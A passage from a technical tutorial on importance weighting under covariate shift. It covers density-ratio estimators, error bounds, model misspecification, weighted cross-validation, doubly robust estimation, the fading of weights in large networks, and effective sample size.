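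| Two density estimates | Two separate density fits | Cross-validation on each sample | 1.07 |
| Kernel mean matching | Quadratic program, one unknown per source example | No built-in procedure | 0.98 to 1.20, depending on σ |
| KLIEP | Iterative convex optimization | Held-out target inputs | 0.94 |
| Logistic regression with Gaussian kernels | Iterative convex optimization | Ordinary cross-validation | 1.06 |
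| uLSIF | One linear system | Closed-form leave-one-out score | Not included |

KLIEP had a lower average error than unweighted training on all nine data sets, by 1% to 14%. Weights estimated by logistic regression lowered the error on five data sets and raised it on four, by up to 30%. Kanamori and colleagues report that uLSIF is about as accurate as the best earlier method, and faster.

The developers of KLIEP and uLSIF produced these results on benchmarks with mild shifts. They created the shifts by accepting target examples with a probability that depended on one input. If that input were evenly spread, no weight would exceed 1.5. The results therefore support using weights when the shift is small, but they are little help in choosing a method when it is large. For a modest number of numerical inputs, uLSIF is a reasonable first choice because it takes little computation to tune. For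 images and text, where Gaussian similarity between raw inputs means little, a neural network classifier is usually more practical.

### What happens as the distributions separate

With equal sample sizes, a classifier output of 0.99 gives a weight of 99, and an output of 0.999 gives a weight of 999. Both outputs classify the input as coming from the target sample. On a target input, the logistic loss is 0.010 for the first and 0.001 for the second, so training does little to correct a classifier that outputs the wrong one.

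Large weights are hard to estimate because there are very few source examples in the regions where they occur. Suppose 100 of the pooled inputs lie in a region where each has probability s of coming from the target. If s = 0.99, we expect one to come from the source, and there is a 37% chance that none does. If s = 0.999, the chance that none does is 90%. A region without any source examples is therefore compatible with the weights for both values of s, and with much larger ones.

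If the classifier separates the samples perfectly, the data do not determine the ratio. Suppose every source input is below 0 and every target input is above 1. Any probability curve that rises steeply across the gap fits almost perfectly, and a steeper curve always fits better. As the curve steepens, the weights on the source examples shrink towards zero, and how far they shrink depends on when training stops or how strong the penalty is. Rescaling the weights to average 1 makes them look ordinary, but they still reflect those settings and not the data.

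A flexible classifier can perfectly separate the training inputs even when p = q, because it can memorize which sample each input came from. The weight for each source example should therefore come from a classifier that was not trained on that example.

With the classifier method, or uLSIF with a small penalty, a mean source weight well below 1 is a warning that the source lacks part of the target. KLIEP forces this mean to be 1, so it cannot provide the same warning.

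### Telescoping estimation

Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann (2020), in *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation*, call this failure the "density chasm". In their experiments, classifier-based estimates usually worked well when the KL divergence was below about 20 nats (natural-log units) and were often severely wrong above it. (Their numerator density, p, is the target here.) A divergence of 20 nats means that the log weight averages 20 over the target, which corresponds to a weight of e²⁰, or about 485 million. The age-group shift has a divergence of 0.51 nats, but Rhodes and colleagues note that the divergence can easily reach hundreds of nats in high dimensions.

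A simple example shows that limited data alone can cause the failure. The target and source were both normal distributions, with standard deviations of one millionth and 1 respectively. The classifier had the correct form and a single unknown parameter, which was fitted by grid search to rule out optimization problems. With 10,000 samples, the estimate was still far from the truth, because the expected number of source points within three target standard deviations of the centre was only 0.02. Over the range tested, the sample size had to grow exponentially for the error to fall linearly. The divergence in this example is only about 13 nats, so 20 nats should not be treated as a safe limit.

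Their solution is to replace one very easy classification task with several harder ones. They construct intermediate distributions p₁, …, p_{m−1} between the target and the source, and write

q/p = (q/p₁) × (p₁/p₂) × … × (p_{m−1}/p).

When the ratios are multiplied, the intermediate densities cancel, leaving the first numerator over the last denominator. A single classifier would have to output 0.999999 to produce a weight of one million. With six steps of equal size, each ratio is 10, and each classifier only has to output 0.91.

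The method has three stages:

1. Pair random target inputs x₀ with random source inputs x_m, and blend each pair to create intermediate samples. For continuous inputs, the k-th blend is √(1 − a_k²) x₀ + a_k x_m, where a_k rises from 0 to 1. For discrete inputs, the blend takes some components from x₀ and the rest from x_m.
2. Train one classifier for each neighbouring pair of samples. The classifiers share most of a neural network and have separate output layers.
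3. At any input, multiply the estimated ratios together.

On the one-parameter example, this method gave almost exactly the right answer from the same 10,000 samples. It also accurately estimated mutual information, a measure of dependence between variables, at values above 30 nats. It improved on single-ratio methods in representation learning and in energy-based modelling, which fits an unnormalized density to data. These applications need the ratio itself and do not involve reweighting a labelled sample, so they are only indirect evidence that the method would work for covariate shift.

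In telescoping, each classifier trains on one pair of neighbouring samples, but the estimated ratios are multiplied together at the same input, so every classifier needs to be accurate there, even if the input is unlike any it trained on. Rhodes and colleagues did not find this to be a problem in their experiments but say that it needs more analysis. Errors can also compound. If ten ratios are each 10% too high, their product is about 2.6 times the true value. The user also has to choose the number of steps and their spacing. *Statistical applications of contrastive learning* (2022) describes a later version by Choi and colleagues that lets the number of steps go to infinity, so the user no longer has to choose it, and that improved performance. *Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions with High Discrepancy* (2023) describes a different method from 2021, which keeps a single ratio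 but changes the loss and the optimizer. That method covers exponential families, which include the normal distribution.

Telescoping has a more basic limit under covariate shift, because it creates intermediate inputs but no new labels. In the one-parameter example, even the exact weights would be useless for training, because the source sample almost certainly has no labelled examples where the target inputs lie.

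### Ratios without an upper bound

Most theory about estimated weights assumes that the ratio has a maximum. For example, Sugiyama, Suzuki and colleagues (2008) proved in *Direct importance estimation for covariate shift adaptation* that KLIEP converges, assuming that the ratio stays between a fixed positive minimum and a fixed maximum. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (Liu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) removes the need for a maximum.

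The ratio can be unbounded even when the shift is not large. In one of their examples, the source is uniform between 0 and 1 and the target has density −ln x. The weight goes to infinity as x approaches 0, but its mean square is only 2, so the chi-square divergence is 1. The age-group example has a larger divergence, 1.78, even though no weight there exceeds 5.

Their estimator first compares the target with a mixture of source and target. For an equal mixture, this gives the relative ratio φ = 2q/(p + q), which cannot exceed 2. The estimator computes φ by a kernel method related to kernel mean matching, caps the estimate just below 2, and converts it back to a weight with w = φ/(2 − φ). This conversion is as sensitive as the classifier formula. A φ of 1.98 gives a weight of 99, and a φ of 1.998 gives 999. The cap limits this sensitivity and rises slowly as the sample grows.

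Two conditions support the convergence proof. The first is that E_p[wᵐ] is finite for some m above 2, which excludes the earlier pairing of a t-distributed target with a normal source. The other is that φ is smooth enough for the kernel model to represent it, with a number ι ≥ ½ measuring the smoothness. With n unlabelled inputs from each distribution, the root-mean-square error of the weights under the source then falls, with high probability, at least as fast as n to the power

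−(ι/(2ι + 1)) × (1 − 4/m).

The exponent, which is rearranged from the paper's formula, shows that the bound shrinks as the sample grows only if m is above 4. At the minimum smoothness, ι = ½, halving the bound takes about 16 times as much data if all moments are finite and 256 times as much if m = 8. Heavy-tailed weights therefore take much more data to estimate, even when the theory covers them.

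### From weight error to prediction error

Zhang and colleagues bound how much wrong weights can harm the final model. Suppose the loss is always between 0 and 1. For any model, replacing the true weights with the estimated ones changes the weighted average loss by at most the average absolute error in the weights. This can make the chosen model look too good and the best model look too bad, each by up to that amount. The chosen model's target risk therefore exceeds the best available by at most twice the average weight error, plus a term for sampling error that falls roughly as 1/√n_s. The result assumes that the true ratio has a maximum.

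The bound can be very loose. Suppose the estimated weights in the age-group example are 4 for the old and 0.667 for the young. The average absolute error in the weights is 0.9 × 0.111 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.2, so the bound on the excess error rate is 40 percentage points. For the model in that example, the wrong weights change the estimated error only from 11% to 9.2%. The harm from weight errors depends on whether they occur where models differ in their losses.

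Liu, Fan and colleagues study how error in the estimated weights affects a kernel regression model trained with squared loss. They show that, with a large enough unlabelled sample, estimated weights can give nearly the same convergence rate as known weights, and that this rate is nearly the best possible for any method. If there are n labelled examples and every moment of the weights is finite, the guarantee for all the smoothness levels they consider needs about n^(1 + 1/(2ι)) unlabelled inputs from each distribution. For 1,000 labelled examples, this is a million unlabelled inputs from each distribution at ι = ½, where the requirement is n², and about 32,000 at ι = 1. These figures only illustrate how the requirement grows, because the theorem also has constants that a practitioner would not know. With fewer unlabelled inputs, the near-optimal rate holds only for a limited range of smoothness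 in the true input-label relation.

The proof also assumes that the kernel model can represent the true relation between input and label. It therefore does not cover misspecified models, for which Sugiyama, Suzuki and colleagues consider weighting most necessary. Liu, Fan and colleagues list this case as an open question. They also note that the penalty, the cap and the conversion back to w all bias the estimated weights, and leave correcting this bias to future work.

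## Training and selecting a model with the weights

The first decision is whether to use weights, because even accurate ones can improve a model only when the available models have to trade accuracy on some inputs against accuracy on others. If one model is the best at every input, it has the lowest expected loss under any weighting, and the weights only add noise.

### Misspecified and correctly specified models

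*When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues, 2023) summarizes Shimodaira's result for maximum likelihood. With enough data, unweighted training finds the model with the smallest KL divergence from the true input-label relation, averaged over the source inputs, whereas weighted training minimizes the average over the target inputs. If the model family contains the true relation, the divergence can be zero at every input, so both methods find the true relation. If the family is misspecified, they generally find different models, and the weighted one is the best in the family for the target.

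Fitting a straight line to y = x² shows the difference. Suppose x is 0, 1 or 2, with the probabilities below. The last two columns give the predictions of the least-squares lines fitted to a large source sample.

| x | y | Source probability | Target probability | Weight | Unweighted line | Weighted line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.22 | −0.21 | −0.95 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 1 | 1.42 | 1.42 |
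| 2 | 4 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 4.5 | 3.05 | 3.79 |

The unweighted line has a slope of 1.63. It fits well at 0, where the source has many examples, but is almost one unit too low at 2, where the target has many. Its mean squared error is 0.19 on the source and 0.49 on the target. The weighted line has a slope of 2.37 and a lower target error of 0.19, but it fits badly at 0, so its source error is 0.49. A quadratic fits all three points exactly with or without weights, so its error is zero on both distributions.

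A correct model family is not enough if the source lacks some of the inputs. If x = 2 never occurred in the source, infinitely many quadratics would pass through the other two points, with different values at 2.

### What weights cost when the model is correct

If the true relation is a straight line plus noise with variance σ², and x has the same probabilities as before, then a line is the correct model and training converges to it with or without weights. With n source examples, the expected squared error on the target exceeds the best possible by about 3.15σ²/n without weights and 4.72σ²/n with them. Weighted training therefore needs about 1.5 times as many examples for the same accuracy, because the weights make the fit depend heavily on the noise in the labels of the few source examples at x = 2.

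Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023) prove a general result of this kind in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*. Their bound uses the Fisher information, a matrix that measures how precisely an average example determines the model's parameters. Let I_p and I_q be this matrix for the source and target inputs, and d the number of parameters. For a large enough sample, the excess target risk of unweighted maximum likelihood is, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, at most a constant times

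tr(I_q I_p⁻¹) × log(d/δ) / n.

The trace, tr, is the sum of the diagonal entries. It is large when the target depends on parameters that the source inputs give little information about. In the straight-line example it is 3.15, and without any shift it would be 2, the number of parameters. Ge and colleagues also prove that no method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor. Shimodaira had shown only that unweighted maximum likelihood is the best of the weighted likelihood methods in large samples. The new result covers all methods and does not require the weights to have a maximum.

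They argue that the case where the model family contains the true relation is increasingly relevant, because large modern models can represent almost any relation and so are approximately correct. However, their guarantee applies only above a sample size that grows polynomially with the number of parameters. It may not cover a network with more parameters than training examples, even if the network is flexible enough to represent the true relation. They also cite work by Ma and colleagues on kernel models, which have no fixed number of parameters. For these models, unweighted training can be worse than the best method even when the model family contains the true relation.

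Whether a model is close enough to correct also depends on the sample size. Suppose that the true relation is y = x + 0.1x² plus noise with variance 1, and we again fit a line. Ignoring the curvature adds about 0.003 to the target error of unweighted training, however large the sample. Weighting adds noise that raises the target error by about 1.58/n, where n is the number of examples. Weighted training therefore does better only above about 530 examples.

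### Flexible models can be misspecified too

Gogolashvili and colleagues extend the analysis to kernel ridge regression, which minimizes squared error plus a penalty on the complexity of the fitted function. The kernel determines the model family, which can range from straight lines to very flexible functions. For any set of weights, they bound the target error relative to the best function in the family by the sum of two terms. The first shrinks as the sample grows. The second, which more data cannot reduce, is the distance between the best function for the distribution that the weights imply and the best function for the target. This second term is zero when the weights are correct or when the family contains the true relation. In the latter case, even constant weights add no error that persists as the sample grows.

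They illustrate this with the function exp(−1/x²ᵏ), with source inputs centred on 0 and target inputs on 1.5. For k = 1 the function is smooth, and a Gaussian kernel did slightly better without weights. For k = 25 the function is almost a step, which a Gaussian kernel represents poorly, and weighting helped. They also fitted the smooth function with polynomial kernels of degree 1 to 7, and weighting clearly helped at degree 1, which is a straight line. A Gaussian kernel can approximate a step more and more closely as the data grow, so the advantage of weighting for the step probably comes from limited data and the complexity penalty.

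Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2022) cite a result by Wen, Yu and Greiner that suggests a test of whether a model family needs weights. Their own paper, *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, returns below. Wen, Yu and Greiner showed that if a model achieves zero loss without weights, in a problem with a convex loss, it also minimizes the loss when an adversary chooses the weights. A family that passes this test has no trade-off for the weights to settle. With noisy labels the loss is rarely zero, but the same idea gives a practical check:

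1. Fit the model without weights, with the estimated weights, and with a few deliberately extreme sets of weights.
2. Compare the predictions of the fitted models on the target inputs.
3. Repeat the fits on random resamples of the source data to see how much the predictions vary by chance.

If the weighted and unweighted predictions differ by more than chance would explain, the model family is probably misspecified in a way that matters for this target. In the first example, the line fails this check because its slope changes from 1.63 to 2.37, and the quadratic passes. A large neural network may also pass because it has memorized the training examples and fits them all under any weights. In that case, passing is no evidence that it will predict well on the target.

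### Importance-weighted cross-validation

A practitioner usually has several candidate models, such as weighted and unweighted versions, or versions with different penalties. Ordinary cross-validation estimates their source risk and so can pick the wrong one. Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller proposed importance-weighted cross-validation in 2007 to correct this. It works as follows:

1. Split the labelled source sample into K parts.
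2. For each part, train every candidate on the other K − 1 parts.
3. Multiply the loss on each held-out example by its weight w(x), and average over the held-out part.
4. Average the K results for each candidate, and choose the candidate with the lowest score.

The weights in step 3 are necessary even for a candidate that was trained without weights, because the score must estimate the target risk. With the true weights, the score is an unbiased estimate of the target risk of a model trained on a fraction (K − 1)/K of the data. In the straight-line example, ordinary cross-validation on a large sample would give the unweighted line a score of 0.19 and the weighted line 0.49, and would select the unweighted line. Importance-weighted cross-validation reverses the two scores and selects the weighted line.

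The score can be noisy when a few examples have large weights. In the sample of 900 young and 100 old people from the first section, each error on an old person adds half a percentage point to the weighted error rate. Suppose two classifiers make the same predictions except on ten old people, and the first is right on six of them and the second on four. The first then has a weighted error rate one point lower. But if the two were equally good, chance alone would produce a difference with a standard deviation of about 1.6 points, so the choice between them would be close to arbitrary.

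Choosing the model with the lowest of many noisy scores also makes that model look better than it is. The practitioner should therefore estimate its performance on examples not used to choose it, preferably labelled ones from the target.

### The doubly robust correction

Weighting is one way to estimate a model's target risk. Another is to learn from the source data how the expected loss depends on the input, then average the predicted loss over the unlabelled target inputs. The doubly robust estimator combines the two methods. Robins, Rotnitzky and colleagues developed estimators of this type for missing data in the 1990s.

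Let r(x) be the model's true expected loss at input x, and r̂(x) a fitted estimate of it, called the outcome model. With estimated weights ŵ, the doubly robust estimate of the target risk is

(1/n_t) Σⱼ r̂(x′ⱼ) + (1/n_s) Σᵢ ŵ(xᵢ) [ℓᵢ − r̂(xᵢ)],

where the first sum is over target inputs, the second is over source examples, and ℓᵢ is the observed loss on source example i. The first term is the average predicted loss on the target. The second uses the source labels to correct the outcome model's errors, with more weight on inputs that are common in the target.

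If we fit ŵ and r̂ on separate data, the expected value of the estimate is E_q[r̂] + E_p[ŵ(r − r̂)]. The true target risk is E_q[r], and the reweighting identity turns E_q[r̂ − r] into −E_p[w(r − r̂)]. The bias is therefore

E_p[(ŵ − w)(r − r̂)].

This is the average product of the two errors, so it is zero if either the weights or the outcome model is correct everywhere. The table shows this for the age-group example, where the true target error is 11%. The wrong weights are 0.667 and 4 instead of 0.556 and 5, and the wrong outcome model predicts an error rate of 15% for old people instead of 20%.

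| Weights | Outcome model | Weighting alone | Outcome model alone | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Wrong | 11% | 8.5% | 11% |
| Wrong | Correct | 9.2% | 11% | 11% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 9.2% | 8.5% | 10.5% |

In the last row, two moderate errors multiply to give a small one. But a large error in the weights can make the doubly robust estimate worse than the outcome model alone. If the estimated weight on old people were 50 instead of 5, the wrong outcome model alone would still give 8.5%, while the doubly robust estimate would be 33.5%.

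Both parts of the estimator get their information about losses from the source labels, so the estimator, like weighting alone, does not correct for a change in the relation between input and label. If the source contains no old people, the correction term has no examples of them, and the estimate for them depends entirely on how the outcome model extrapolates.

The same idea can train a model. Suppose a practitioner has to use a simple model h, perhaps because people need to check its predictions by hand, but can also fit a more flexible model g to the source. For squared loss, the doubly robust objective is

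(1/n_t) Σⱼ (h(x′ⱼ) − g(x′ⱼ))² + (1/n_s) Σᵢ ŵ(xᵢ) [(h(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² − (h(xᵢ) − g(xᵢ))²].

The first term trains h to imitate g on the target inputs, and the second corrects for g's errors. In the straight-line example, g could be the quadratic, which fits the source exactly. The second term is then zero, and h becomes the line with a target error of 0.19 even if all the estimated weights are wrong.

### Why weights can lose their effect in large networks

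A binary classifier usually produces a score and predicts the positive class if the score is above zero. The margin of a training example is its score if its label is positive, and minus its score if its label is negative, so a positive margin means a correct prediction. Training data are separable if some setting of the parameters gives every example a positive margin, and training can usually find such a setting for a large network.

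The usual losses for classification, including the logistic and cross-entropy losses, behave like e⁻ᵐ when the margin m is large. Multiplying such a loss by a weight gives

w e⁻ᵐ = e^−(m − log w).

An example with weight w has the same loss as an unweighted example whose margin is smaller by log w. For a weight of 256, the difference is only 5.5. On separable data, training can always reduce the loss by making all the scores larger, so the margins keep growing. A difference of 5.5 matters when margins are around 10 but hardly at all when they are around 1,000.

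Suppose a classifier with score ax + b has two training points, a negative one at x = −1 and a positive one at x = 1, and the positive point has a weight of 256. Gradient descent trains the classifier by repeatedly changing a and b a little in the direction that most reduces the loss. Under the exponential loss, b approaches half of log 256, or 2.77, while a grows without limit. The boundary between the classes is at −b/a, so it moves from about −0.55 when a is 5 to −0.0055 when a is 500. It approaches the midpoint between the two points, where it would be without the weights. This is the maximum-margin boundary, which lies as far as possible from the nearest training points.

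*Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) proves that, for any linear classifier on separable data, weights that lie between two fixed positive numbers affect how quickly training approaches the maximum-margin boundary but do not change that final boundary. When the data are not separable, the weights do affect the final boundary, because the classifier must make some errors and the weights help determine which. For networks, the paper shows that as the penalty on large parameters shrinks to zero, the solution's margin approaches the same maximum under any weights bounded in this way.

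In theory, the weights could still matter after many training steps. The bound by Xu and colleagues on the distance from the maximum-margin solution shrinks in proportion to 1/log t, where t is the number of training steps, so going from 10,000 steps to a million reduces the bound by only a third.

Weights can also have no effect on the final model when the loss does not have an exponential shape. This can happen in a linear regression with more parameters than examples, trained by gradient descent on squared error starting from zero. Every step adds a combination of the training inputs to the parameters. If the inputs are linearly independent, only one such combination fits every label exactly, so training arrives at it whatever the positive weights are. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2023) gives a broader analysis that covers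 methods that change the weights during training, including some forms of distributionally robust training. For sufficiently overparameterized models, the result was close to that of unweighted training, and adding a penalty did not help if it was too small to affect the fit to the training data.

### Experiments on networks

In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2019) discovered experimentally that the effect of the weights can fade during training. They trained an image classifier on 5,000 cat images and 5,000 dog images, using 17 ratios between the weights of the two classes, from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the classifier assigned more test images to the class with the larger weight. After 1,000 epochs (passes through the training data), the share of images classified as dogs had no clear relation to the weights.

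The differently weighted models also mostly agreed on individual images. On average, 82% of them gave a test image the same label, compared with 78% of models trained with the same weights from different random starting points. The two figures are not quite comparable, because the first uses a majority vote over nine starting points for each set of weights, which removes some of the random variation. Flipping 5% of the labels did not restore the effect of the weights. The classes were no longer truly separable, but the network could still memorize the wrong labels.

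The training method made a large difference:

- Early stopping, which ends training before the margins have grown very large, preserves the influence of the weights.
- L2 regularization, a penalty on the squared size of the parameters, restored part of it. The penalty keeps the parameters from growing without limit, so the margins stay finite.
- Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, did not restore it. Dropout does not penalize large parameters.
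- Batch normalization, which rescales the signals inside the network, preserved some of the effect in a residual network after 1,000 epochs. Byrd and Lipton could not say exactly why.

Removing examples of one class from the training set had a lasting effect on the predictions, and weights did not undo it. By the margin argument, removing an example differs from giving it a small weight because an example with a weight of 1/256 still has to be on the correct side of the boundary, while a removed example, whose weight is zero, does not constrain the boundary.

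Despite these findings, weights can still affect a model in ordinary use, because practitioners may stop training before the model settles. Byrd and Lipton also trained BERT, a language model, to recognize whether two sentences mean the same thing. People usually train BERT on such a task for three or four epochs, but the models with the most extreme weights took over 100 epochs to settle.

The weights in these experiments also depended on the class, so the experiments tested label shift rather than covariate shift. The mathematics of the margin applies to any fixed positive weights, including those for covariate shift, but there is little direct experimental evidence for that case. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (Vo, 2025) tried to test it by merging cats with dogs and cars with trucks into two classes, then changing the proportions within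 each class between training and test. Validation accuracy was about 50% for every method, even without a shift, so the experiment cannot show whether weighting works.

### Choosing a stopping time, a penalty or a different loss

Byrd and Lipton were troubled that the effect of the weights depends on an apparently unrelated setting, such as the strength of the L2 penalty, and asked how to choose that setting. One way is importance-weighted validation, which selects the combination of stopping time and penalty with the lowest weighted loss on held-out source examples. The weights still affect this loss because the network has not memorized the held-out examples. But restoring the weights' influence on training may not improve the model. Xu and colleagues warn that early stopping and strong penalties also change the margins, which affect how well the network performs on new inputs.

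Wang and colleagues propose instead using a loss that falls as a power of the margin m, such as 1/m, once m is large enough. The weights then affect the ratio between margins, and this effect persists as the margins grow. In the example with two points and a weight of 256, gradient descent on the 1/m loss makes the positive point's margin 256^(1/3), or about 6.3, times the negative point's. The boundary settles at −0.73 even as the slope keeps growing.

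This loss has a provable advantage in a simplified label-shift problem, in which the inputs of each class form a cluster in a high-dimensional space. Suppose one class has τ times as many training examples as the other, while the test set is balanced. If τ is large enough, the maximum-margin classifier has an error of at least 1/8. With the new loss and a weight of about τ³ on the rarer class, the error can approach zero. The correct importance weight is proportional to τ, so for a class imbalance of 10:1, the theory gives a weight ratio of about 1,000 instead of 10. The new loss therefore restores the influence of the weights, but the best weights for it are no longer density ratios.

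Wang and colleagues also tested the loss on networks trained until they fitted every training example. One task was to distinguish cats from dogs, with ten times as many cats as dogs in the training data. The other was to predict hair colour from photographs of faces, where the proportions of men and women with each hair colour differed between training and test. With weights, networks trained with the new loss were up to 9 percentage points more accurate than those trained with cross-entropy. Raising the weights to a power of 1.5 or 2 further improved accuracy with the new loss but made little difference with cross-entropy.

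Early stopping improved both losses, and the new loss kept a significant advantage only on the cats and dogs. Discarding examples from the more common groups and training with ordinary cross-entropy was also a strong alternative. After extensive tuning, another loss, designed for imbalanced classes, was 2 points better on the cats and dogs, a difference within the uncertainty. Neither task was a pure covariate shift, because the weights depended on the label. For covariate shift, it is reasonable to try early stopping and an L2 penalty first, and to include the new loss among the candidates compared by importance-weighted validation.

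### Dynamic importance weighting

The methods described so far estimate the weights once, before training. For images and other complex inputs, the source and target can be easier to compare using the features the network learns, but these change throughout training. Dynamic importance weighting therefore alternates between updating the weights and updating the network. Fang, Lu and colleagues (2026) describe a faster version in *Accelerated Dynamic Importance Weighting with Versatile Divergence-Minimizing Estimators*.

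Their method needs a small set of labelled examples from the target. This allows it to estimate weights w(x, y) that depend on both the input and the label, so it does not have to assume covariate shift. In its main form, each training step works as follows:

1. Draw a small batch of source examples and a small batch of labelled target examples.
2. Compute the network's current loss on every example in both batches.
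3. Adjust the source weights so that the weighted distribution of source losses comes closer to the distribution of target losses. The adjustment starts from the most recent weights and usually takes a single gradient step.
4. Update the network with the weighted source losses.

The original version used kernel mean matching and solved the full optimization problem for every batch. The faster version makes the short adjustment in step 3 instead of solving the full problem. It can also use KLIEP, least-squares fitting or a method based on the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one distribution would have to move to match another.

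Fang and colleagues tested the methods on two kinds of shift. They used pictures of clothing to test a shift in class proportions. Half of the classes had 1/50 as many training examples as the others, and the labelled target set had ten examples per class. The original method reached 78.1% accuracy and took 23 seconds per epoch. The four faster versions reached 76.9% to 77.9% in 7 to 8 seconds. Training on the small target set alone gave 65.6%. The main comparison for this shift leaves out unweighted training on the full source sample, so it does not show how much of the improvement came from the weights.

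The other shift was label noise. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, 40% of the training images were given wrong labels, and 20,000 correctly labelled images were kept as the target set. The faster versions reached 63.3% to 65.9% accuracy, compared with 57.7% for unweighted training and 11.6% for training on the correctly labelled images alone. The original method was too slow to complete this test.

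The label-noise result is good evidence that changing the weights during training can improve a large network, but the benefit may come from effectively removing many mislabelled examples, which tend to have high losses and whose weights can fall to zero. Label noise changes the relation between input and label, and a shift in class proportions usually does too, so neither experiment tests whether dynamic weighting helps when only the inputs have changed. The convergence proof does not show that it helps either, because it guarantees only that training approaches a point where the gradient of the weighted source loss is zero, and a model at that point can still have high target risk.

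## How much shift a sample of a given size can correct

A source sample can correct only a limited amount of shift, even with exact weights, and less when the weights are estimated. As the target moves away from the source, fewer source examples resemble it, and those few carry most of the total weight.

### Effective sample size

Suppose we use the weights w₁, …, wₙ, rescaled to sum to 1, to average the losses of a fixed model on n source examples. If the losses are independent and all have variance σ², the variance of the weighted average is

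σ² Σ wᵢ² / (Σ wᵢ)².

An ordinary average over m target examples has variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the effective sample size:

n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ².

It equals n if all the weights are equal, and 1 if a single example has all the weight. In a large sample, the mean weight is close to 1 and the mean squared weight is close to E_p[w²], so the effective sample size is close to

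n / E_p[w²] = n / (1 + χ²).

*Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation* (Maia Polo and Vicente, 2020) proves this convergence for weights with a finite mean square. In the age-group example, the mean squared weight is 2.78, which is why 1,000 source examples were worth about 360 target examples.

The formula assumes that the loss varies equally at every input, which is often untrue. In the age-group example, old people have both the large weights and the higher error rate. The weighted error rate is therefore only as precise as one measured on about 200 labelled target examples. Metelli, Faccio and colleagues (2018), in *Policy Optimization via Importance Sampling*, note that other versions of the effective sample size account for the quantity being averaged. The usual version depends only on the inputs, so a practitioner can calculate it before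 training any model.

The effective sample size also gives an error bound without the equal-variance assumption. Sanz-Alonso and Wang (2020), in *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling*, review a bound on the mean squared error of averages with rescaled weights. For a loss between 0 and 1, it implies that the root-mean-square error of the estimated target risk is at most 1/√n_eff, with n_eff = n/E_p[w²]. When the risk is an error rate, its estimate therefore has a root-mean-square error of at most 10 percentage points at an effective size of 100, and at most 1 point at 10,000.

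### Two normal distributions

Let the source be a standard normal distribution, N(0, I), in any number of dimensions, and let the target be the same distribution with its mean moved by a vector δ. Dividing the two densities gives

w(x) = exp(δ·x − |δ|²/2).

Under the source, δ·x is normal with mean 0 and variance |δ|². The mean of e^z for a normal variable z is the exponential of its mean plus half its variance, so

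E_p[w²] = exp(−|δ|² + 2|δ|²) = exp(|δ|²).

Under the target distribution, δ·x has mean |δ|², so the mean log weight, which is the KL divergence, is |δ|²/2. The table gives the effective size of a sample of 10,000. Its accuracy column gives the accuracy of the best possible classifier for telling source inputs from target inputs, with equal numbers of each.

| Shift, in standard deviations | Length of δ | Classifier accuracy | E_p[w²] | Effective size | exp(KL) |
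|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 in one input | 0.5 | 60% | 1.28 | 7,788 | 1.1 |
| 1 in one input | 1 | 69% | 2.72 | 3,679 | 1.6 |
| 2 in one input | 2 | 84% | 54.6 | 183 | 7.4 |
| 3 in one input | 3 | 93% | 8,103 | 1.2 | 90 |
| 0.5 in each of 10 inputs | 1.58 | 79% | 12.2 | 821 | 3.5 |
| 0.5 in each of 20 inputs | 2.24 | 87% | 148 | 67 | 12 |
| 0.5 in each of 40 inputs | 3.16 | 94% | 22,026 | 0.45 | 148 |

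Keeping an effective size of 100 requires about 5,500 source examples for a shift of 2, about 810,000 for a shift of 3 and about 890 million for a shift of 4. Collecting more source data is therefore realistic for a moderate shift but not for a large one.

The last three rows show the combined effect of many small shifts. When the inputs are independent, their mean squared weights multiply. Each input that shifts by half a standard deviation contributes a factor of 1.28, which cuts the effective size by 22%. Maia Polo and Vicente prove that adding an input never raises the large-sample effective size, whatever the distributions. An input that shifts lowers the effective size even if that input is unrelated to the label.

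### Differences in spread

The source and target can also differ in spread. If they are one-dimensional normal distributions with the same mean and standard deviations σ_p and σ_q, the general formula that Sanz-Alonso and Wang give becomes

E_p[w²] = σ_p² / (σ_q √(2σ_p² − σ_q²)).

The mean squared weight is finite only if the source standard deviation is greater than 1/√2 (about 0.71) times the target's. Cortes and colleagues derive the same condition. The mean squared weight grows much faster as the source becomes narrower than the target than as it becomes wider. A source twice as wide as the target has a mean squared weight of 1.51, so about two thirds of the sample remains effective. A source 0.75 times as wide has a similar value, 1.59, but the value rises to 5.6 at 0.71 times and is infinite at 0.70.

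Cortes and colleagues explain what goes wrong when the source is much narrower than the target. Suppose the two have the same mean, but the source's standard deviation is 1 and the target's is 10. In a sample of 1,000 from the source, the furthest point is typically only about 3.4 from the mean, so the sample covers the middle of the target but misses almost three quarters of it. That point has a weight of about 34, compared with 0.1 for a point at the centre. A larger sample does little to reduce the furthest point's influence, because its weight grows almost in proportion to the sample size.

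They also tested the condition in a small classification experiment. The source and target were each an equal mixture of two normal distributions in the plane. In both, one component was centred at the origin. The other was centred 2 units away, along the horizontal axis in the source and the vertical axis in the target. Points within the unit circle around the origin were positive, and the classifier had to be a line touching that circle. When the source's standard deviation was 0.3 times the target's, importance-weighted training still had an error near 50% with 5,000 examples, and the error varied widely over 40 runs. When the ratio was 0.75, just above the threshold, the error fell quickly as the sample grew.

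The weights had no upper limit at either ratio, so having a maximum weight does not determine whether weighting succeeds. *Notes on "Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting"* (2012) gives another example of unbounded weights under a small shift, using two normal distributions with the same width and means of 0 and 0.05. The weight grows without limit in the tail, but hardly any inputs fall there, so the mean squared weight is only 1.0025.

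### Guarantees for a trained model

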